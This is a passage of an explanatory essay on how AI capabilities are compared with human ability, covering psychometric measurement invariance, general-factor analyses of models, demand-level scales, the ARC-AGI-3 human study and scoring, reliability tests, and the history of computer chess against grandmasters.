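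They would want further scrutiny of a system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties before drawing conclusions. It could match almost anyone in the sample, but no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the top percentile is ten people, and the chance that the sample includes someone with a one-in-a-million talent is only about 0.1%. In a country with 50 million adults like those sampled, about 500,000 would do better than the system at any given faculty.

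A stricter rule would require the system to beat the best person in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around the top score is hard to measure because that score depends on who took part. Testers would have to recruit the best specialists to find out whether a system had surpassed them.

The list of faculties also omits abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems can perceive the world with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and can produce images directly. A test of human faculties does not measure such abilities, so it could understate a system's overall ability even if it measured every human faculty perfectly.

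### Whether the tests measure the same thing

A test that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a machine. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving human tests to AI with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not show that the robot was dead.

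Their argument rests on how psychologists develop a test. They start with a theory of some trait that they cannot observe directly, write questions that should reflect it, and give the questions to people from the target population. They then check statistically that the answers vary together in the way the theory predicts, and drop or rewrite questions that don't fit. Every step uses human answers. A simple model of the result for one question is:

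*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ × *ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

*X*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *ξ* is the person's true level of the trait. *α*ᵢ is the expected score when the trait is zero, *λ*ᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait, and *ε*ᵢ is random error.

Suppose *α* is 2 and *λ* is 3 for people, while *α* is 8 and *λ* is 0.5 for language models, perhaps because similar questions are common in their training data. Ignoring error, a score of 8 then means a trait level of 2 for a person and 0 for a model. A tester who used the human formula for both would greatly overestimate the model's trait level, even though its answers were as good as the person's.

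A test has *measurement invariance* when this cannot happen. The formal condition is:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*F* is the distribution of scores and *g* is membership of a particular group. The equation means that among individuals with the same level *y* of the trait, knowing their group does not help us predict their scores. Psychologists use this condition to check whether a test is fair to groups such as non-native speakers. Sühr and colleagues argue that unless it holds, we cannot take a model's score on a human test to measure the same trait as it does in people.

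Personality questionnaires show how easily a model can get a human-looking score without having the trait being measured. They ask people how far they agree with various statements, some of which are worded in reverse, so that agreeing lowers the score. If a model gives the same answer to every statement, the two kinds cancel out and its score falls near the middle of the scale, where the average person also scores.

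Their detailed check concerns personality, so it does not prove that invariance fails for every intelligence test. A thorough check would also be hard to run, because researchers would need a representative sample of models and nobody has settled what that would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of the same few.

Cognitive tests provide some direct evidence. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave three classic tests to ten models from 2025. In one, the player looks for a token hidden in a set of boxes, opening them one at a time and trying not to reopen empty ones. Eleven people also played, and they had difficulty remembering which boxes they had opened. They scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and did almost perfectly across the test when they could see a record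 of their moves.

Several models scored close to zero on the same hard version, even though they always had the record. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture, which gave no new information. So a low score reflects forgetting in a person, but in a model it can reflect trouble using a picture it has been given.

Raven's matrices, in which test-takers complete a pattern, showed a similar reversal. People got 81% of the picture version right but only about 44% of a text version made of letters and symbols, while the models did better with text. A tester could therefore put either people or models ahead by choosing the format. On the text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or beat the people.

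The difference may be shrinking, however. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the conditions that were hard for each model with those that were hard for people. The patterns for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as two people's patterns match each other, while the other eight models showed little agreement or even the opposite pattern. The study had few participants, so this is only weak evidence that invariance might fail for some models and roughly hold for others.

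The main reply to Sühr and colleagues, which they accept, is that scores can still be used to compare performance. If a model answers more questions correctly than 99% of people, it did better than they did on those questions, whatever trait lies behind the answers. They also accept that benchmarks rank models well, at least when the models have similar training data. But they reject using a test result to draw conclusions about what the test left out.

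The purpose of testing people is to infer from the result what else they can do. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also look up a case without inventing it, because people who can do one can nearly always do the other. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up.

This argument limits what both high and low scores can show about whether a model has surpassed people. A model that fails a test of working memory may have some other way of doing the jobs for which people need working memory. The safest response is to test the work itself where possible, and to rely on a trait only where there is evidence that it also predicts how well machines do on new tasks.

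### General factors among models

Several researchers have looked for a general factor in models by treating them like people who all took the same exams, and they have found one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Both figures are higher than the usual 40% to 60% for people.

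The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where one factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell over time, from 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80% for seven models from the following six months, and to 64% for four models released from September 2024 on.

The paper interprets this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, as some developers train them to reason at length. That may be true, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it. With only four models and four benchmarks, one factor would typically account for around 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. The paper acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the pattern.

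It is also unclear what the factor is. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on different tests rise together even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. Removing the effect of release date lowers the 90% to 77%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor in such analyses largely reflects model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the model. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model was better at predicting results on tests it had not used. Ilić and Gignac think the scores reflect what models have learned, which they call achievement, more than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

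Even a perfect general factor among models would not place them on the human scale, because the factor depends only on the correlations between scores, not on how high the scores are. If we took 20 points off every model's score on every benchmark, the correlations and the 90% would stay the same, but the models would compare much worse with people.

The models' scores on the factor have the same limitation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* converts them to a scale on which the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, gets 0 and the strongest, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, get 100. GPT-4 gets 58, but the scale includes no human scores.

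A strong general factor doesn't rule out a jagged profile either. Suppose every model's score for reading pictures is one fifth of its score in mathematics. The two scores are then perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for 100% of the variation and the models, compared with each other, seem to differ only in general intelligence. But if people score 50 on both, the best model could score 100 in mathematics and 20 in reading pictures, which would put it far ahead of people in one ability and far behind in the other.

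### Scales that do not use percentiles

If human percentiles can't distinguish between scores above the human range and rankings of models don't compare them with people, another option is to measure how demanding a task is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, several kinds of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty such as how long a task takes.

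Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. In a classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each level and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

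A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions for which that scale is the most demanding. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If a tester repeated the level 5 questions 500 times each, the percentage would fall below 40%, while the ability would still be 4.3. The ability would also stay the same if other models improved, unlike a score based on a general factor.

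This approach avoids part of the objection from Sühr and colleagues, because it judges a scale partly by how well it works for machines. Zhou and colleagues used the levels to predict whether a model would succeed on questions it had not tried. Their predictions were better than those of several standard methods when the questions came from unfamiliar benchmarks. This is some evidence that the abilities are real features of the models and not just summaries of particular tests.

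As a rule of thumb, a question is at level *l* if a group of 10ˡ people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who could answer it. If a fraction *p* of people can answer it, the chance that nobody in the group can is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 10ˡ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3 ÷ 10ˡ, so about 3 people in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question, and about 3 in 100,000 a level 5 question. By this rule, an ability of 4.3 means an even chance of answering questions that about one person in 6,700 could answer.

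That last figure deserves little trust, since Zhou and colleagues based the rule on rough rates of educational attainment and did not test it on people for each scale. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix this. They object that "human level" usually means the average of whichever people were easy to recruit, often students or online workers from rich countries. They want each level to correspond to a share of the whole world's population:

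*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

*L* is the level of a question, *p* is the fraction of all people who could answer it, and *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. But *B* could have a different value, and it could vary between abilities. If *B* were 3 for some ability, one person in 243 could answer a level 5 question, compared with one in 100,000 if *B* were 10. A model that reached level 5 on both scales would be much further beyond most people on the scale where *B* is 10.

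To estimate *B*, Romero and colleagues took human results from sources including PISA and TIMSS, two international studies of schoolchildren, and the UK Biobank, a large health study. None of these represents the world's population, so they gave a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone alive. They checked the method by using the results of a smaller group within a sample to predict those of the full sample, and report that the best version had low errors. This check does not show that the method works for the many people who never take such tests. After the adjustment, current models rank higher among people in knowledge than in other abilities.

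A scale based on rarity also has an upper limit. There are about eight billion people, so with *B* = 10 the hardest question that anyone alive can answer is at about level 10. Higher levels could only be based on descriptions of what the questions demand, and there would be no human results to check those descriptions against.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, so it can compare models released years apart, even if the older one took tests that are now saturated. Epoch AI fixed the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June. GPT-5.5 Pro's uncertainty range is about 159 to 165, so the index does not show which model was better.

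These numbers are unrelated to IQ scores, though they look similar. A score of 150 means a model is as capable as GPT-5, and no point on the scale represents a typical adult or an expert. The index can show that models are improving and how quickly, but not when they surpass people.

Adding people to the index would not be simple, because an index of this kind uses models' results to judge which benchmarks are hard. Counting objects in pictures is hard for models, so an ordinary person who took a counting test would earn a very high score for something a child can do. The same person might get almost nothing right on a university mathematics test and score far below every leading model. A single number can summarise models fairly well because they tend to find the same things difficult, but people find other things difficult, so their place on the index would depend mostly on which tests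 they took.

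## Benchmarks with a measured human score

A more direct way to compare AI systems with people is to give both the same tasks and see which does better. This doesn't require deciding which trait the tasks measure. But the human score always comes from particular people working under particular conditions, and the first claims that computers had surpassed it were based on very few people's scores.

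### Early claims

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and gets five guesses per photograph. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported a program that got 4.94% of the photographs wrong. The human error rate they compared it with, 5.1%, came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised less, got about 12% wrong.

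The program's lead over Karpathy was only 0.16 percentage points, which is effectively a tie. His score was based on 1,500 images, so its standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 1,500), or about 0.6 percentage points. The categories also included 120 breeds of dog, which suited a program trained on over a million labelled photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general.

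Similar claims about language followed. In SQuAD, a program answers a question by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. In January 2018 a program from Alibaba picked exactly the expected phrase for 82.44% of questions, against 82.30% for people. The human figure came from comparing one worker's answers with other workers' answers, so someone who chose "in 1912" when the others chose "1912" lost the point. Three years later Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of harder language tasks, where the human score was 89.8.

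Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined both benchmarks in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding). They found that people and programs had often answered different sets of questions. On several SuperGLUE tasks, the programs answered the whole test but people answered only about 100 questions. Some of the official answers were wrong, and the benchmarks' makers said little about who the people were or how much they were paid.

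The human scores also came from different methods. Some are averages of individual scores, and others are the score of a majority vote. The choice of method can easily change whether the program or the humans score higher. If five people are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. A program that scores 90% would score higher than each person but lower than the majority vote.

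### ARC-AGI-3 and its human study

A much more careful comparison began in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark follows co-founder François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. It consists of 135 small video games, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

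Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that a container can turn and pick up paint, then use it to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They checked that random moves would almost never solve any level beyond the introductory one.

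ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, and nobody told them the study was about AI. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives slightly different totals of 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

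About ten people tried each candidate game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans" in this sense, which doesn't imply that a typical person, or any single person, can solve every game. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the private games are significantly harder, so the rate there is probably lower.

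The two-person rule allows some games that most people fail. If 20% of people can solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will solve it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 62%. The "100%" therefore describes what groups of about ten people can solve between them, with different people solving different games. The foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar gap between group and individual performance. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports testing 407 people and keeping puzzles that at least two had solved. The average score was 60%, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test*.

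### Scoring by number of actions

Finishing a game is not enough for a high score on ARC-AGI-3. The score for each level depends on how many actions the system took compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a system spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths.

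Under this rule, a typical person would also score well below 100%. In one public game with six levels, the median player of 12 completed two. Those two levels account for 3 of the 21 points of weight (1 + 2), so a player who completed only those two would score at most 14% on that game, however efficiently they played.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was at first the second-best result among about ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, shortly after the launch, ARC Prize replaced it with the median result of the players who had completed the level, because it had found a game in which one unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach. Under the old rule, one lucky player could set a baseline that others could not match by skill alone.

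ARC Prize also began giving extra credit for beating the baseline, up to 115% on a level, because players who far outperformed the baseline on most levels were losing marks for one poor level. It estimates that the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, so they do not explain the much larger rise that followed. But they lowered the standard for a score of 100% from a very good player to a typical successful one.

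The median successful player is still better than the median person. If 42% of players finish a game and we rank everyone who failed behind them, the median finisher on the last level did better than about 79% of those who tried. When very few people finish, the baseline depends on one or two individuals. For an even number of finishers, the rule takes the slower of the middle two, so if only two people completed a level, the slower one sets the baseline.

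Because of the extra credit, a system can also get a perfect score without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as requiring this. Suppose a system gets 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game but is only 90% as efficient as the baseline on the last, which earns 81%. Its weighted average is (10 × 115% + 5 × 81%) ÷ 15, or about 104%, which the rules cap at 100%.

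### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.37%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to explain the low scores. The models often identified the effect of a move but not the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Breakout or Tetris.

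Sometimes a model finished a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click moved its character to a new place. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100.00% on 17 November, by which time models from Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%. Some other recent models scored much lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% in September and several smaller models released in October at below 6%.

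The score for GPT-6 depends on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other one, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both on 55 private games, and these are four of the six settings it tried:

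| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

GPT-6 Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

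The Provider Adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Someone who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would probably do badly too. Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, published before GPT-6 came out. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies on the same terms.

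Evidence supports the objection to custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of another game, where it had scored zero without the harness. On a different game, it scored zero both with and without the harness. A high score with a custom harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

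GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the basic human fee at $12.78 per attempt, so the model cost about 27 times as much. If people solve 42% of games, the human cost is about $35 per solved game, including the bonus, and the model's cost is about ten times that. The human fee mostly pays for people's time, however. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

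### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The makers found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. They had thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people.

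GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It tracked objects and coordinates in its own shorthand, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This looks much more like learning the rules than trying moves until something works.

The comparison has weaknesses. People were paid for solving a game but not for solving it in few moves, and trying a key takes a person almost no effort. If they had been trying to save moves, GPT-6 Astra's lead might have been smaller. They also had a time limit, while the model could think at length before each move without lowering its score. So the result shows that the model needed less experience of the games than these people used.

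TNW reported that OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare that the era of AGI had begun. ARC Prize disagreed, although it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its reasons were that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more complex and open-ended.

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it held this position before the benchmark was beaten. The position is also consistent. If AGI means being able to learn anything people can learn, then a system that fails at one kind of game is not an AGI, while one that succeeds has shown only that it can learn that kind of game. But this also means that the benchmark could never have provided strong evidence that AGI had arrived.

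Developers can also give a model practice by generating huge numbers of similar games and training it on them, and the technical report suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, its reasoning used the standard code for the colours, which nobody had given it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this by making the private games very different from the public ones. That makes memorised solutions unlikely, but a model could still have become good at this general type of game, as could a person who had played a lot of video games.

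### The floor and the ceiling

Most benchmarks measure what a system can do at its best, which Kelly and colleagues call its ceiling. They designed Humanity's First Exam to measure the floor, meaning what a system can do every time. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

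As the first section described, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% when only consistent success counted. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. So they could answer the questions, but not reliably. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best consistent score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-success-in-four score and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

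Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four tries, which makes the exam harder for models. But those five models came from the spring of 2026 and did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's remaining errors are not simply a result of choosing questions it had failed.

A small error rate matters most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 98% of the time. Two systems with almost equal scores on a test of single answers can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete long tasks. Errors matter less when failed attempts can be thrown away, as when a mathematician needs only one correct proof, than in work like a pharmacist's, where they can't be.

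People make careless mistakes too, especially when they are bored, so a fair comparison of reliability requires testing the same people repeatedly on the same kinds of question, rather than assuming they would always answer correctly.

Inconsistency explains only some of the failures on easy questions. On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers were on questions about pictures, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. Before Su and colleagues added GPT-6 Astra to HumanSightBench, all eight models failed the same 16% of questions on all three tries. That share was 61.8% for counting questions. A model that fails a question every time probably lacks the ability to answer it.

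### How to collect a human score

In a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that most claims about superhuman AI lacked a good enough basis. They recommend that researchers decide which population they want to measure, recruit enough people to represent it, and give people and models the same questions and comparable instructions. They also recommend reporting the uncertainty in the human score and publishing enough detail for others to check it.

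In 2026, benchmarks still varied widely in whom they tested to get a human score. *VISTA* (2026), which tests models on interactive visual tasks, lists the human scores behind several benchmarks. One came from two computer science graduate students, another from 16 adults with university degrees, and a third from 106 online participants. All three scores can appear in a chart as "human".

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, reports separate scores for high-school students, doctoral students and engineers, with 12 people in each group, which is more informative than a single human score. The whole test has 14,381 questions, too many for one person, so each participant answered a selection of 153. The researchers left out two abilities on which people in a trial run got everything right, and two that they could not test in people. The human comparison therefore does not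 cover some areas where people and models might differ most.

*PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, had five people answer 300 randomly chosen questions. Their scores ranged from 84% to 87%, with an overall score of 85.3%. The choice of questions alone gives the overall score a standard error of up to √(0.853 × 0.147 ÷ 300), or about 2 percentage points. A model that scored 87% on the full test would therefore not be clearly ahead of even these five people. Their similar scores are also weak evidence of how much scores vary in the wider population.

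Testing more people does not fix errors in a benchmark's answer key, which are sometimes serious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

By these standards, the ARC-AGI-3 study is unusually good. It tested hundreds of people on new tasks, gave them the same information as the models, and published recordings of every attempt at the public games. However, its participants all lived close enough to visit one testing centre in San Francisco, and most games had only about ten players. The researchers also excluded people who rushed through the games without much effort. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do, but it raises the human score above what a random visitor would achieve.

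### What passing the baseline leaves open

A system that beats a well-measured human baseline has done better than the people tested on the same tasks. If the tasks were new and private, it probably did so without memorising answers. For GPT-6 Astra and its successors, such a result is strong evidence that they can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from very little experience, which leading models could not do in March.

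A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is much weaker evidence about other tasks, even similar ones. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles based on CAPTCHAs, the checks that websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts. In 57% of failures across the leading models, the model carried out every click and drag accurately but had misread the picture, most often by misjudging depth. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately uses games that are easy to see, so that the difficulty lies in the reasoning. A model could therefore master them and still have trouble with a puzzle in which one object stands behind another.

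ARC-AGI-3 also cannot show how far ahead of people a system is. Everyone in the study was new to the games, so the results don't show how well an expert with a month of practice could do. The designers removed every game that fewer than two people could solve, so a system has no chance to solve one that people can't. Several models also score near 100%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

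The choice of tasks can also favor people. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so people will be ahead on each new version when it appears, however capable AI has become. The size of that early lead is weak evidence of how people and AI compare overall. It would be more informative to know how hard the designers had to search for such tasks, and whether they could still find any. In November 2026, Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench showed that designers could still find them, although most involved looking at pictures.

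## How the crossing was recognised in chess and Go

Chess and Go allow a more direct comparison than any benchmark, because people and machines can play each other. In both games, machines went from losing to the best players to beating them, and almost everyone now accepts this. In chess, that agreement came roughly nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, which are numbers estimated from game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then:

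expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal players have a *D* of 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, which is about 91 points from 100 games. Players gain rating points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose them when they do worse. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2500 as the level for a grandmaster and notes that only 11 people had ever reached 2800.

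Unlike an IQ score, an Elo rating can show how far a machine is ahead of the best person, but only if the machine fails to win some games. The formula puts a player who wins every game infinitely far ahead, so a perfect score gives only a minimum for the lead.

### Deep Blue in 1997

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

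Deep Blue scored 58% against Kasparov in their six-game match in 1997. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 points per game, which is close to the match's actual figure, the average over six games has a standard error of 0.4 ÷ √6, or about 16 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 58% gives a range from 26% to 91%, so Deep Blue could have been anywhere from about 180 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 400 points stronger. If it had kept scoring 58%, its lead over an even score would have reached two standard errors after about 92 games.

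The games don't make Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov look more decisive. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes how Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw. A draw there would have tied the match at 3–3. Kasparov also missed at least one win in the fourth game and lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening mistake on move seven.

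Schaeffer and Plaat think the flaw at the end of the second game matters less than how well Deep Blue had played until then. Kasparov was one of the best-qualified judges in the world, yet he could not believe that a machine had found one superb bishop move, and he suggested that people might have been helping it. It made no sense to him that the same machine missed the draw a little later. Programmers explained that Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three, and that everything that mattered for that move lay within the range of its search, while the draw lay slightly beyond it.

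Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue, told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that even going into the final game, he had thought a drawn match was the most likely result. IBM declined a rematch because it felt it had achieved its goal. In a recollection published by Chess Tigers, a grandmaster who played against computers in the following years is still convinced that Kasparov was much stronger than Deep Blue, a view that six games were too few to disprove.

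### Sonas's forecast

The next matches seemed to support the doubters. In 2002 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain, and early in 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior.

That October, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) argued in *Man vs Machine* that computers might never surpass the top players, or might take many years to do so. He collected all the games he could find, apart from very fast ones, in which a program on the best available hardware played someone rated 2700 or more, and added up the score for each event. The last seven events had all ended level, and neither side had won one for five years. A decade earlier, the best players had been about 300 rating points ahead, equivalent to a score of 85–15 over 100 games. Sonas concluded that machines had closed this gap but that people were now improving just as fast.

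His other measurements supported the same conclusion. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reported that the computers' results against people corresponded to a rating of 2444 in 1995–1997 and 2647 in 1998–2000, but only 62 points more in 2001–2003. That last rise came from games against weaker opponents, while people rated above 2550 were doing as well against computers as they had five years before.

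He also found that machines did better as a match went on, probably because their opponents got tired, although he did not see this in tournaments. People could therefore improve their results by playing shorter matches. A few weeks after the forecast, Kasparov drew a short match with another version of Fritz, 2–2.

### From Bilbao to Bonn

The balance between grandmasters and programs ended within a year. In October 2004, three grandmasters played three programs in Bilbao, Spain. According to ChessBase's *Bilbao Man vs Machine*, the grandmasters were former world champion Ruslan Ponomariov, the teenager Sergey Karjakin and Veselin Topalov, then fifth in the world. The programs won 8.5–3.5, and ChessBase reports that their only loss was Karjakin's win against Junior. Fritz, one of the two most successful programs, ran on a laptop. The machines won a second match in Bilbao in 2005 by 8–4,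 according to ChessBase's *8:4 final score for the machines*.

In June 2005 Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, played six games in London against Hydra, a computer built for chess. He drew one and lost the rest. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) collected reactions to the match. The grandmaster John Nunn thought such contests were nearing their end, but pointed out that Kramnik had insisted on a copy of the program he was going to play months in advance, while Adams could not have a copy of a machine like Hydra. The chess writer Mig Greengard thought Adams had prepared so little that the games showed only that Hydra was very strong, and that a narrow win over a well-prepared Adams would have been more convincing.

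Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* took the result as proof that computers now played better than people. Some readers disagreed. One wanted to see a machine beat the world's best player after that player had studied it at length with help from other grandmasters.

Kramnik, the reigning world chess champion, lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006. ChessBase (2006) describes an unusual concession that let him see the program's library of prepared opening moves until the game left it. Before the match he had called the machine the favourite but put his own chances at 40–50%, according to ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. The Washington Times (2006) reported that he overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game and that the program outplayed him in the sixth.

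Taken alone, this match settled little more than the one in 1997. A score of 67% over six games is only about one standard error above 50%, and if Kramnik had drawn the second game, the final score would have been 3.5 to 2.5 again. The case rests on the whole series:

| Year | Contest | Machines' score | Machine's moves | Opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
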